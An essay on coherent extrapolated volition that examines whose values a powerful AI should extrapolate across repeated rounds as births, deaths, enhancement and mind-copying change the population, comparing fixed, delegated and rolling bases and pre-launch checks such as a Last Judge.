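# Whose values count when extrapolation is repeated and the population has changed

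## Whose values are extrapolated, and why a second round reopens the question

A person's extrapolated volition is what that person would want if they knew more, reasoned better and were more the person they wish to be. Some proposals for very powerful AI would have the system act on people's extrapolated volition instead of their present wishes, and repeat the calculation as time passes. Between calculations, people die and others arrive, some may alter their own minds, and if minds can run on computers, anyone with enough hardware may be able to make many copies of them. The question is whose values the later calculations should draw on.

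### From one person's wishes to humanity's

The best-known of these proposals comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then called the Singularity Institute. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, while his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense of the word, is for box B, because he would have asked for box B had he known where the diamond was.

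This case is easy because the Fred who knows where the diamond is differs from the real Fred by a single fact. Fred would need years of education to say what the code of a superintelligence should look like, and they might change him into someone today's Fred would not recognise. To find his answer, an AI would need a procedure (Yudkowsky calls it a "dynamic") that takes a detailed model of Fred's mind and works out how its wishes would develop, changing the model but not Fred himself.

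Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is the collective version. The AI extrapolates everyone's wishes, as though people "had grown up farther together", and acts where the results agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal on an explanatory website, gives the example that nearly everyone would want not to end up as paperclips, so the AI should prevent that, but people might never agree about pizza toppings, so it should leave those alone. Agreement depends on how strong and settled people's wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong and settled wish of 10% of humanity might counter a weak and confused preference of 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

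Recent writers have doubts about extrapolation itself. *Position* (2026) shares the aim of an idealised target but objects that CEV requires a solution to the whole extrapolation problem. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. Resolving both doubts would still not settle whose values to extrapolate.

### Choosing the base

The extrapolation base, or "the base" for short, is the set of minds whose values the AI reads and extrapolates. Defining it as "humankind" does not settle who belongs to it. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists doubtful members, including embryos, fetuses, brain-dead people, and patients with severe dementia or in a permanent vegetative state. Bostrom also asks whether each hemisphere of a split-brain patient, whose two half-brains no longer communicate normally, should have its own weight. The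 list also includes the dead, future people, higher animals, digital minds and extraterrestrials.

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, adds cases closer to ordinary politics. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and young people are on the whole more accepting of gay and transgender people than their elders, so a base of only adults would be less accepting than a base of everyone. Excluding dangerous psychopaths for safety would require someone to define who counts as one, and ideas of madness have changed a great deal over the centuries.

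Baum argues that the AI cannot work out for itself whose values count, because a procedure that collects opinions about who should belong must already collect them from somebody. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. Yudkowsky accepted the point: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He chose the people alive at launch, mainly because that boundary is simple and includes everyone involved in present politics.

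### Why the calculation would run again

A round is one complete extrapolation. Yudkowsky called CEV an "initial dynamic" and never meant the first round to be the last. Programmers would probably not get the procedure exactly right, so an early use of it would be to ask which procedure humanity would prefer instead. The answer might be a better way of extrapolating, a constitution, a legislative procedure, or something that is not an AI at all. Yudkowsky calls this self-revision renormalization, and it can also change whose values are extrapolated. The first round draws on "humanity's billions as they exist today", and the extrapolated majority then decides whether to include chimpanzees in the next.

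Renormalization can happen without any change in the population. A fast enough machine might complete a hundred revisions in an afternoon, with practically the same people in the base each time, until the procedure stabilized. Turnover, meaning change in who belongs to the base, matters because answers also go out of date. Yudkowsky expected humanity's extrapolated volition to change as people grew up and made decisions that nobody could yet predict, and he wanted the AI to keep options open until then. An AI that waits has to extrapolate again later, when some of the people whose minds it first read will be dead.

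### What can change between two rounds

Some notation helps to keep the possibilities apart. Let B(t) be the base at round t. Let w(i,t) be the weight of member i in that round, meaning how much i counts in the combined result, and let v(i,t) be i's extrapolated values, which the AI works out from i's mind as it stands at that round. The result is

R(t) = F( { v(i,t), w(i,t) : i ∈ B(t) } )

where F is the rule that combines them. In the simplest version v(i,t) gives a score to each course of action x, and the AI takes the x with the highest weighted total:

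S(x,t) = Σ w(i,t) · v(i,t)(x), summed over all i in B(t).

CEV's rule is more complicated than a sum, since it depends on how settled a wish is and treats prevention differently from promotion. But a sum is enough to show how the result can change while F stays the same.

Suppose the base is five people with equal weights, of whom three favour plan X and two favour plan Y, all equally strongly. X wins by three to two. Y wins the next round if one supporter of X switches to Y. Y also wins, by four to three, if two newcomers who favour it join the base, even though nobody has changed their mind. Or the same five people may keep their views while each supporter of Y now counts double, and Y again wins by four to three.

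Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, makes nearly the same division, into standing (who counts), measurement (what they value) and aggregation (how the values combine). The match is imperfect because Baum's aggregation covers the rule F as well as the weights. Someone who wants a different result can kill rivals, forcibly assimilate them, or gerrymander.

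The headcount rule gives equal weight to every mind in the base. It is familiar from elections, but it still needs a defence. A reader's comment on the Arbital page lists several alternatives: equal weight for each living person, equal weight for every creature an AI could plausibly extrapolate, weight according to present influence, equal weight for all humans who have ever lived, and weight for the people who would have existed in future generations. Some of these change the base and others change the weights. The commenter thought none of them was obvious enough for people to settle on without argument.

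### Births, deaths, migration, enhancement and copying

A birth adds a member whose values hardly exist yet. Yudkowsky doubted that a six-month-old's mind contains anything that points towards adulthood, and feared that extrapolating it by itself would produce a kind of super-infant. A child who enters the base at birth therefore changes it twice, first by arriving and then by growing up. Governments have tried to steer births for political ends. Baum cites Israel's fertility policy, which aims in part to maintain a Jewish majority, and the forced sterilisation of particular groups in many countries.

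Deaths also change who is counted, so the result can change even if no survivor's values do. Baum's example is the genocide of Indigenous peoples, who tend to place more intrinsic value on nonhumans and future generations than other populations. A count of the people alive today gives those values less support than it would have without the killings.

Whether migration changes the base depends on where the designers draw its boundary. If the base is all living humans, a move from Lagos to Toronto doesn't change who is included, though it may in time change what the migrant or the neighbours value. If the base is the population of a territory, the same move takes the migrant out of one base and into another. CEV has this problem to some extent, because the Arbital page uses "existing humans" in one place and "everyone-on-Earth" in another, and these will be different groups once some people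 live elsewhere.

Enhancement, the deliberate improvement of a mind's capacities by technology, changes a member of the base. It also changes the membership if the enhanced person is no longer the same person. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, adapts from Bostrom a set of conditions under which a human being would survive enhancement: the changes come gradually and add to old capacities without destroying them, the person keeps their memories and many of their basic desires and relationships, and they freely choose each step. These conditions assume a psychological account of identity. On the rival, biological account, a person is a living organism and lasts as long as its metabolism does. A sudden and total redesign of someone's mind would fail the psychological test but could pass the biological one, so two designers who agreed on all the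 facts might still disagree about whether anyone had left the base.

Copying is harder to classify. It applies to digital minds, which run on a computer and may be emulated human brains or AIs of another design. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or a further instance of the person who was copied. If each copy is a new person, ten copies add ten members to B(t). If they are further instances, the membership of B(t) stays the same, but we still have to decide whether that one member should get more weight for running in eleven places. Copies that lead separate lives will also diverge, so one person could become several without anything resembling a birth. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a report on expert forecasts, lists parallel instances of the same program among the complications in deciding what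 counts as a distinct digital mind. *Artificial Persons* (2026) points out that "one person, one vote" presupposes persons who are discrete and easy to count.

Shulman and Bostrom observe that copying could also compress population changes that take humans several centuries into a fraction of one lifetime, limited mainly by hardware. Thirty-three doublings would turn one mind into more than eight billion. A fully mature mind of the latest version could replace a deleted one immediately, whereas human parents wait nine months for a baby.

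The other difference is that whoever makes the new minds can know what they will value. Parents cannot choose their child's politics, but an exact copy starts with the values of its original, and Baum thinks it may be possible to infer an AI's ethical views from its source code. Knowing what a mind wants today is not the same as knowing what it would want after long reflection, but someone who copies their own mind does not need to know the latter. If the extrapolation depends only on the state of the mind, original and copy extrapolate to the same values, and a headcount rule counts those values twice. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that "reliably support any cause", a society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds.

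### Being counted and being cared about

A mind outside the base may still be protected if the people inside want it to fare well, because that wish is part of what the AI extrapolates and acts on. This is the Arbital page's main reply to people who would include animals in the base. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so even a small group strongly opposed to it should be able to prevent it, though they would have to use some of their influence to do so. The people inside could also decide to admit outsiders to the base.

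Moret, whose proposal includes all sentient beings, replies that this makes the interests of those left out depend on whether those included care about them. The same would be true of a base made up only of men, or only of the chief executive of the company that built the AI. On reflection the men might well give women's interests full weight, but it would still be wrong to risk that they would not when a wider base was available. Moret thinks the risk is greater for animals, given what humans already do to them on factory farms.

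How well insiders' concern protects people who are left out seems to depend on who is left out. Baum thinks leaving out children may not matter hugely as long as their parents' values are extrapolated, because parents invest heavily in their children's success. Future generations are less protected, since studies typically find that people value them less than the present generation.

Membership does not guarantee good treatment either. A member whose wishes few others share can lose in every round. If the AI extrapolated an infant's volition in isolation, the infant might not want the rescue that adults would want for it. Bostrom and Shulman accordingly separate moral status from political power. They suggest that copies made by illegal mass-replication might face limits on their political power that similar minds with a different origin would not, even if both had the same moral status.

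Members of the base may still care about people who arrive after launch and are excluded from it, but if that concern runs out, those people have no say. There are four main positions on whether they should have one. With a fixed base, the designers choose the members once, usually the people alive at launch, and every round uses that same set. With a delegated base, the extrapolated wishes of the earlier members decide who belongs later. A rolling base consists, at each round, of whoever exists then. Counting in advance already gives weight to the minds that the AI expects to exist after it acts, although its action helps determine which minds those will be.

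## Keeping the base fixed at the people alive at launch

Yudkowsky would extrapolate "existing humans", and he defends that choice most fully in his replies to frequent questions on Arbital. Some people ask why the base should not also include mammals, the dead, or every intelligent being in the universe. Others ask why, if he leaves those out, the AI's builders should not extrapolate only themselves. None of his replies is about people born after launch, but most of the reasoning applies to them too, and it makes the strongest case for choosing the base once and not changing it.

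### The case for existing humans

Yudkowsky first answers someone who wants mammals in the base by saying that they may be wrong about how much mammals matter. If they are right, humans who thought about it long enough would agree, and an AI that acts on humanity's extrapolated wishes would protect mammals or even begin to include them in the extrapolation. If they are wrong, the extrapolation will reveal the mistake, whereas putting mammals in from the start could make it permanent.

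He adds that caring about an animal's welfare is different from wanting to act on its extrapolated wishes, which might be very strange. He imagines the other animals outvoting humanity and choosing a world in which they rule as god-emperors over suffering animals of other kinds.

As Yudkowsky recognises, both answers would also justify limiting the base to the AI's builders. A programmer could say that she may be wrong to include the rest of humanity, and that if including them is right, extrapolating her own volition will reveal this and lead to their inclusion. She could also fear that other people's extrapolated wishes contain something horrible.

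Yudkowsky rules this out for political reasons. The builders need other people to support the project or at least let it go ahead, and those people will be angry if a few programmers take the world for themselves. Other mammals do not sponsor the project and cannot obstruct it. He thinks it is fair that a vegan has to spend some of her own influence protecting them, because the programmers have no particular reason to favour her over someone who does not care about them.

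The dead are a harder case for him. Some of them contributed, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote about machines that improve themselves, and their extrapolated wishes would be less alien than those of any other outsiders. He still leaves them out because it is simpler to include only the living. He adds that the AI can include the physicist Leo Szilard later if a supermajority of the extrapolated living would think it just, and that if they would not, Szilard will not be there to object.

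Yudkowsky calls a boundary of this kind a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without much discussion because it stands out. He thinks agreement is easiest before anyone knows what the AI will do. At that stage Alice cannot give Carol a good reason to prefer Alice's extrapolated volition to Bob's, unless Carol expects Alice's to be closer to her own, in which case they may as well extrapolate everyone's volition. They can also agree now on what Dennis and Evelyn should do with an AI that nobody has built yet, and set up checks to hold them to it. A fixed base suits such an agreement because all the parties know in advance whose wishes will count.

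People born after launch are in much the same position as Szilard. They cannot withdraw their support today, and the members can admit them later if that turns out to be right, but may be unable to remove them once they have a say. But a base that can admit new members is not strictly fixed, and Yudkowsky's proposal allows the first round to change the base for the next. Anyone who wants to close the base for good has to give up the claim that insiders can correct a wrongful exclusion, which leaves simplicity and political power as the arguments for closing it.

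Moret rejects the argument from error. We may be wrong in either direction about whether a being matters, and a being wrongly left out may suffer for our mistake. Moret would therefore include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient (having good or bad experiences). Moret and Yudkowsky disagree partly about who would notice the mistake. Yudkowsky relies on the insiders to discover that they have wronged an outsider, but if their extrapolated wishes include no concern for the outsider, the procedure will not detect the error.

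### The base as a coalition

Some later defenders of CEV rely entirely on the political reason. In their view, a place in the base has nothing to do with moral status. They argue that each person would ideally like the AI to follow only that person's own values, which may include a great deal of concern for others. People share control because they would otherwise fight over it, and only the humans who can affect what gets built need to reach an agreement. Cows have no such influence, so nobody needs to bargain with them, but they will still get whatever the members of the coalition want them to have.

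This makes Moret's comparison with a base made up only of men less damaging, since women could resist such a base and cows could not. But the coalition argument gives no reason to include women in a society where they have been made powerless. Someone who finds that unacceptable must think that membership in the base depends at least partly on something other than power.

The aim of avoiding conflict also doesn't support giving everyone the same weight. Heads of state and the staff of AI companies can do far more than a farmer to obstruct or seize such a project, so a real bargain would probably favour them. The commenter on Arbital who saw no obvious choice among the rival weightings makes this point. If the aim is to avoid conflict, the natural approach would be to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to defect, but equal weights take influence away from almost every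 researcher, investor and regulator.

The commenter then imagines becoming dictator of the world tomorrow and wanting to treat people decently. People would justifiably object to dividing all resources equally among the living, and also to leaving things as they are. The AI might help by making everyone so rich that shares hardly matter, but only for people who want happy, normal lives. Many people also care about what happens in the world at large, and those wishes compete for resources. The person who replied pointed to two new sections of the page, on selfish majorities and on whom to include, but did not expect them to satisfy the commenter.

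Defenders of the coalition argument reply that the parties may never agree on a complicated bargain. If vegans will not join unless animals count, longtermists unless future people count, and ancestor worshippers unless their great-great-grandparents count, there will be no agreement and the strong will take what they want. A short rule is also easier for outsiders to check in the AI's instructions. Sceptics expect a handful of powerful people to settle the matter among themselves whatever anyone recommends. Both sides are guessing, since no such negotiation has ever taken place. Even if the defenders are right, "one share for each living person" does not specify what happens to a share when the person dies.

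### A list, a snapshot or a set of shares

Suppose everyone agrees that the base is the people alive at launch, B(0) in the earlier notation. There are then at least three things the designers might hold fixed.

Fixing the base at launch could mean fixing one of three things. The first is a list of persons. The AI reads the same people's minds afresh at every round, so v(i,t) changes as they change. The second is a snapshot. The AI stores a model of each mind at launch and starts every later extrapolation from the stored models. The third is a set of shares. Each person receives one share of the total weight at launch, the shares can pass to other people, and at each round the AI reads the minds of whoever holds them.

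| What stays fixed | When a member dies | When a member undergoes enhancement | When someone copies a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of persons | The place lapses, or the AI keeps using its last reading | The AI reads the enhanced mind, if it is still the same person | One copy keeps the place, or the copies share it |
| A snapshot of minds | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| A set of shares | The share passes to heirs | The holder keeps the share | The copies divide the share |

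If members lose their places on the list when they die, the base shrinks. If three of five members support plan X and two support plan Y, the deaths of two X supporters let Y win by two to one, although nobody has joined or changed their mind. Weight shifts towards those who were youngest at launch and those with the best medical care, and members can still gain by killing an opponent. Unless people come to live much longer, the list would be empty after about 120 years. The AI could instead keep its last reading of each dead member, but then the dead would gradually come to govern the living, which Thomas Jefferson thought no generation had a right to do.

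Members' values can still change after the list is fixed, so someone who cannot add members to the base could try to redesign the existing ones. CEV gives more force to strong and settled wishes, so members might gain influence by editing themselves to be single-minded. If a member is already a digital mind, an exact copy has as good a claim as the original to be the person on the list, and the designers would need a rule for choosing between them or dividing the place.

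A snapshot avoids all of this. The AI can still take later events into account by asking what the stored people would want if they knew everything that has happened since launch, so a later round may give a different answer. But a snapshot leaves out the ways people change by living through events, and Yudkowsky wanted the AI to wait for those changes. Infants would fare worst, because the AI would go on extrapolating a six-month-old's mind long after the real person had turned forty.

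People born after launch can still receive shares. The nearest thing to a discussion of this is in the comments on Wei Dai's *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, a short story about a villain who wants to outweigh humanity by copying himself a week before CEV starts. One commenter, Gunnar_Zarncke, compares the people who benefit from CEV with the heirs of a rich ancestor. A child born after the ancestor's death can draw only on its parent's portion if the will is a simple legacy, but every descendant benefits equally if the ancestor has set up a family trust. Only the simple legacy keeps people from giving their values more weight by having children or making copies.

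A drawback of the simple legacy is that equal weights at launch soon become unequal. A couple with one child leaves that child two shares, while a couple with four children leaves each of them half a share, so the only child counts four times as much as each of the four. If people from one-child families marry each other and have one child, and people from four-child families marry each other and have four, the ratio is 16 to 1 in the next generation and 64 to 1 in the one after. A mind that inherits from nobody, such as an AI designed from scratch, has no share unless somebody gives it one.

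### Children born a week too late

Yudkowsky also defends including people who have no power. His examples on Arbital are very young children, tribes who have never heard of AI, and cryonics patients (people frozen after death in the hope of revival) if anyone can bring them back. Ignoring the powerless living seems worse to him than ignoring the powerless dead. He adds that these people will be present in the future the AI shapes, that their relatives might take offence if the AI left them out, and that a boundary without exceptions is simpler.

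A girl born a week after launch will be present in that future too, and for longer than most members of the base. Her parents may take offence if she is excluded. By the next round she is alive and powerless, so the reasons for excluding the dead don't apply to her. Yudkowsky's reasons for including a boy born the week before launch all apply to her as well, except simplicity. Even that exception is doubtful, because "everyone alive" is just as simple when the AI applies it again at each round.

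A defender of the fixed base can answer that people who agree to share control want to know how many others they are sharing it with. They know this if the base is everyone alive at launch, but not if it is everyone alive at each round, and in that case somebody may produce newcomers in bulk. This is a real advantage, but it comes from the danger of mass copying, and a girl with two human parents adds little to that danger. Yudkowsky writes on the same page that if our descendants would predictably want something else in a million years, we ought to take that into account. An AI that extrapolates only the launch population will take it into account only if those people would, on reflection, come to want the same things as their descendants or care what their descendants want.

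Future people's powerlessness is also used to support opposite conclusions. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Longtermist political philosophy*, describe the longtermist view that we can and should improve the very long-run future. In explaining why we are unlikely to be doing all we can for future people, they mention that these people, unlike most other groups, cannot advocate for their own interests. In the case for counting only existing humans, the same inability makes it safe to leave future people out.

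If people are included in the base because they could block the project, anyone who gains that ability should be included too. Defenders of the coalition argument accept this for AI, and would include powerful AI systems whose cooperation humans came to need. Critics add that anyone willing to extend the coalition to future people has a stronger practical reason to extend it to future AIs, which will probably be far more powerful than our biological descendants.

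Whether this can happen after launch depends on how much control the first AI has. If nobody can challenge it, no later mind will be able to demand a place, and the launch coalition will stay in charge permanently. If others can challenge it, the coalition's members will have to bargain again with whoever has become powerful, and the base will not stay fixed, whatever its designers intended. The coalition argument can therefore justify the boundary at launch, but afterwards the boundary holds only while outsiders remain weak.

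Designers could set the boundary of the base by capacity for cooperation instead of by launch date. *Moral value for sentient animals*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a way of granting moral value to all evolved sapient beings, except those of types we cannot form a cooperative alliance with. If designers applied this criterion for moral value to the base, they would include both the boy and the girl, since both belong to a type that cooperates. They would seem to exclude AIs designed from scratch, because these did not evolve.

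### The choice of date

A fixed base needs a date, and one comment on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* questions whether any date is fair. Suppose the designers use the population of about the year 2000, so that the villain's later copies do not count. The commenter asks why groups that grew quickly between 1900 and 2000 should have more weight than those that did not, and what makes the villain's increase less legitimate than theirs. If two groups were the same size in 1900 and one tripled by 2000 while the other stayed the same size, the first group's share of their total weight rose from half to three quarters. Using the 1900 population would cancel that gain but keep the gains from all earlier growth.

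Gunnar_Zarncke answers that the villain did it on purpose, and that society generally treats deliberate acts differently. Jiro, another commenter, replies that groups have also reduced other populations on purpose, typically by mass murder, and that theories about whose values count start from the survivors. Nobody proposes adding a couple of million Carthaginians to make up for those who would be alive if Rome had not destroyed Carthage. Jiro asks why deliberate copying can't shape a legitimate base if deliberate killing can.

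Gunnar_Zarncke then narrows the test, arguing that the Romans were not trying to influence CEV and that people collectively forgive after enough time, so societies have something like a statute of limitations even if individual murderers do not. The narrower test clears the Romans, but it would also clear people whom a fixed date is supposed to stop. Another comment describes a scientist who has never heard of CEV and copies himself into trillions of branches to examine different hypotheses. If the AI starts reading minds while he is at work, he may outweigh humanity without having meant to. Nor does the fact that people eventually stop minding about a massacre show that the resulting weights are fair. The comparison with a will is also awkward, because an heir who kills another heir before the ancestor dies keeps his portion unless the will says otherwise. Designers who wanted to penalise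 killings before launch would likewise have to write that into the rules.

Alexandros, also in the comments, suggests fixing the base at the time when the idea of CEV first appeared, before anyone had a reason to manipulate it. That at least gives a reason to choose one date over another. But Yudkowsky published the proposal in 2004, and by the end of 2026 that base would leave out nearly everyone under 22.

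The dating objection is a good one against anybody who thinks that the numbers on launch day are fair in themselves, but it is a weaker argument for choosing an earlier date. Everyone who was alive in 1900 is dead, so a base of those people would leave out every person who has to live under the AI. The launch date will eventually face the same objection, because about 130 years after launch everyone in that base will also be dead, unless people live much longer than they do now.

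### Minds with an interest in having a say

The arguments for a fixed base mostly concern what its builders and members can agree on. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, consider a similar exclusion from the perspective of the excluded mind. They imagine Emma, a digital mind that a company, OpenMind, develops from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. By the time she is released, her mental abilities match or exceed those of a normal adult. Bradley and Saad describe ten ways the company plausibly wrongs her, and the tenth is disenfranchisement.

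Emma lives under legal, political, economic and social rules that she has no effective way to influence. She cannot vote, own property or enter into contracts on her own. The company does not even let her form political views, in case they anger some of its customers. Bradley and Saad reason that because her mind resembles an ordinary adult's, she has similar interests, including the significant interest that rational agents with such capacities have in a say over the social arrangements that affect them. Denying her any say therefore plausibly wrongs her, however well those arrangements otherwise treat her.

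Bradley and Saad write about how companies might make AI systems safe, but their argument applies directly to a base fixed before Emma exists. An AI that acts on humanity's extrapolated wishes could shape her circumstances more thoroughly than any parliament, yet she is not on the list or in the snapshot. Inheritable shares would not obviously help her either, because she began as a composite of thousands of people. They may all still be alive, and none of them has left her anything.

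A defender of the fixed base could offer Emma ordinary rights instead. If the members' extrapolated wishes favoured this, she could vote in elections, own property and sign contracts, which would remove most of the complaints that Bradley and Saad list. But her vote would count for only as much as the AI allowed, and she would have no part in deciding what it allowed. The defender might add that the members will make sure her life goes well. Bradley and Saad consider a similar defence, that Emma's life is good for her on balance, and answer it with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. I cannot justify stealing $1,000 from a colleague by pointing out that I once supported her pay rise.

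The better defence is that letting Emma in would do more harm than keeping her out. If every digital mind gets a place, whoever can run the most copies may end up deciding for everyone, and billions of people would lose the say that Emma is asking for. Bradley and Saad are suspicious of appeals to the lesser evil, because history is full of atrocities against outsiders for the supposed good of insiders. They do not reject such appeals in principle, and this one is stronger than most because it protects the same interest in having a say. But it supports limiting the weight of mass-produced copies, not excluding Emma altogether, since one digital mind among eight billion people threatens nobody.

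The remaining option is not to create Emma. Bradley and Saad conclude that we should delay developing such systems until someone has resolved the ethical problems. If a ban were effective, a fixed base would disenfranchise no digital minds, because none would exist. But it would still exclude children born after launch. Nobody proposes to stop having children, and a child born the day after launch will grow up to have the same interest in having a say that Bradley and Saad attribute to Emma.

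## Letting the first population decide who is counted next

A fixed base excludes a child born after launch and a digital mind like Emma, even if its members come to think that both should be included. The 2004 version of CEV avoids this with a delegated base. The programmers choose only the first members, the people alive at launch, and the members' extrapolated wishes determine who belongs later. Yudkowsky's example is citizenship for chimpanzees, which a majority of extrapolated humans could grant for the next round. The AI works out the result of such a vote by extrapolation, without anyone casting a ballot.

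### Why the programmers leave it to the members

The argument for letting the first population decide who is counted next is the same as the argument for leaving mammals out of the first extrapolation base. If the first base wrongly excludes anyone, its members can correct the mistake in the next round, whereas a permanent rule about who counts has to be right the first time.

Yudkowsky uses the same reasoning against a rival design, in which the AI would grant each individual's extrapolated wish separately. That design needs a definition of an individual and rules for handling conflicts between wishes, and no single person's wish could change those rules for everyone. A collective procedure can turn itself into an individual one if people want that, but not the reverse. He calls this a "one-way hatch", and says he would start with the individual design if the hatch opened only the other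 way.

If admitting chimpanzees turned out badly, people could reverse the decision, because a few hundred thousand chimpanzees could not outvote eight billion people. Admitting a group that outnumbers the existing members is much harder to undo, since the newcomers would have to agree to their own removal. That is a reason to start with a small base and let it grow.

### Selfish majorities

Members who can add people to the base can also exclude people from it. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if only 20% of people were kind, or would come to care about kindness when the AI extrapolated them. The other 80% would not vote to harm themselves, but they might let anyone with computing power use it however they liked, including to create and torture innocent minds. They might also rewrite the procedure to include only themselves, or make sure the 20% grew up to be as selfish as they were. He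 writes that under CEV as he describes it "this is a real possibility".

Unlike the tortured minds, who were never in the base, the 20% lose their place in a round that counted them. CEV's rule for combining wishes seems to protect them, because it requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and a fifth of humanity would presumably object strongly to its own removal. But Yudkowsky weakened this protection before he published the paper. He had come to think that a sufficiently strong win should rewrite the procedure outright, because a rule that requires compromise is almost impossible to remove if removing it also requires compromise. He gives no figure for how strong the win must be, so 80% might be enough.

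Small minorities can be dangerous too. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection from Thomas Cederborg to one way of combining wishes, a negotiation in which a randomly chosen member becomes dictator if the talks fail. Suppose 1% of members sincerely want to create Hell for everyone else, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. If the other 99% all want the same Heaven, failed talks give them a 99% chance of +1 and a 1% chance of −100, an average of −0.01. They would do better to accept an outcome worth 0, so the 1% can demand practically the whole future. Yudkowsky concludes that negotiations must not use a random dictator as the fallback. The case also suggests that a base might sometimes have good reason to take influence away from a member.

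### Checks before the AI acts

One safeguard in the 2004 paper is a Last Judge. Before the AI acts, a person the programmers chose for tolerance and broad-mindedness looks at the predicted outcome and answers 1 (go ahead) or 0 (stop). Yudkowsky does not let the judge ask for changes, because programmers who could adjust the result until they liked it would be ruling the world themselves. Arbital adds that the programmers should learn nothing beyond the 0, and suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0.

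But a good future may horrify a decent judge. Yudkowsky imagined Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to that. Yudkowsky doubted that he himself would judge ten hard cases correctly, and he was not sure the project would need a Last Judge at all.

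If the judge says no, the programmers may try another way of extrapolating, such as starting from an idealised generic human. Yudkowsky would allow them about three attempts. Choosing among three results gives them 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). Looking through sixteen for one they liked would give them four bits and would amount to gerrymandering.

Arbital describes a more elaborate way of handling selfish majorities. It supposes that 90% of extrapolated humanity would happily allow artificial people to be owned as slaves, while the people who fund, build or tolerate the project find this appalling. The AI then proceeds as follows.

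1. It extrapolates everyone on Earth.
2. It extrapolates the contributors to the project alone, weighted by how much each contributed, and they accept or reject everyone's result. They cannot amend it.
3. If they accept, the AI acts on everyone's result.
4. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but discards any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power.
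5. The contributors accept or reject this fallback result. If they reject it as well, the AI shuts down safely.

The AI also removes tactical thinking from these extrapolations. Otherwise people might change what they asked for to get past the contributors, and the contributors might reject a tolerable first result in the hope of a better one from the fallback. The contributors have to judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow.

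Arbital defends the fallback as poetic justice, arguing that if unilateral action is acceptable, the selfish cannot complain when the contributors unilaterally remove the selfish parts of the extrapolation. In the earlier notation, the fallback lowers w(i,t) for a partly selfish person and may reduce it to zero for a wholly selfish one. One could object that the fallback takes influence from people because of what they would do with unlimited power, which hardly any of them will ever have.

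A more serious weakness is that the check depends on who the contributors are. Arbital assumes they belong to the decent minority. If they belong to the 80% in Yudkowsky's example, they may see nothing horrible in removing the 20%, in which case the result passes the check. Weighting by contribution would probably also concentrate the veto among the staff and investors of a few companies.

### The refusal to write a bill of rights

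The programmers could forbid the majority from removing anyone from the count. A correspondent told Yudkowsky that it felt wrong to leave such things to a vote, and he replied that an AI can find inalienable rights only in people's minds. If the programmers write in a right that most extrapolated people do not recognise, they override the majority's opinion with their own, which Yudkowsky regards as taking over the world.

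He asks what he would advise al-Qaeda programmers to do if they were building such an AI and honestly wanted not to ruin the future. He would not want them to write in their own principles, so he concludes that he should not write in his own. He expects he would get at least three rights out of ten wrong. He guesses that the first round will produce a bill of rights anyway, and that it might bind every later system even if people change their minds.

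This reply is less convincing against a single rule that nobody in the base can lose their place. The programmers have already decided, without asking any majority, that every living person counts in the first round, and the rule would only extend that decision to the second. Yudkowsky could answer that every extra rule is another chance to make a mistake. The rule would also protect the 1% who want Hell, and somebody would have to decide whether it covers each copy of a member. But leaving the rule out is also the programmers' choice, and it favours whoever ends up in the majority.

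### After the first round

Most of these safeguards apply only once. The Last Judge gives one answer. The programmers can switch the AI off only until they set it "irrevocably in motion", and they have no special role after that. The contributors' check comes before the AI acts on the first result, and Arbital does not provide for repeating it. Repeating it would give a small group a lasting veto over everyone else.

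The judge and the contributors can consider later rounds only as far as the AI can predict them. CEV is supposed to wait where the AI cannot predict people's decisions. If a majority's wish to expel the 20% first appears in the third round, nobody outside the base will be able to stop it.

The AI still looks for outcomes that people will regret, which Yudkowsky sees as a built-in escape hatch: "If we scream, the rules change". But once the 20% have been removed from the base, the AI no longer extrapolates them, and their regret matters only if the remaining members share or care about it. A bill of rights from the first round could also remain in force, though a majority that already wanted to expel people would have little reason to adopt one that protected those people.

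### A vote on who may vote

Political theorists call the underlying difficulty the boundary problem. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, quotes Robert Dahl's 1970 remark that the great political philosophers who wrote about democracy almost totally neglected the question of who makes up "the people". Arrhenius also quotes Frederick Whelan, who argued in 1983 that democracy cannot answer this question because a group must exist before it can vote on anything.

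Northern Ireland is one of Arrhenius's examples. A referendum on its future could include only its inhabitants, the whole United Kingdom, or the Irish Republic as well. An old-style Unionist and an Irish nationalist may both be dedicated democrats and still reject each other's choice of electorate.

Another vote does not settle who should be counted. Suppose three outsiders want to join a base of five, and the base refuses them by three votes to two. If the outsiders could vote too, the group of eight would admit them by five to three. Each electorate confirms its own membership, and a vote to choose between the two electorates would itself need an electorate.

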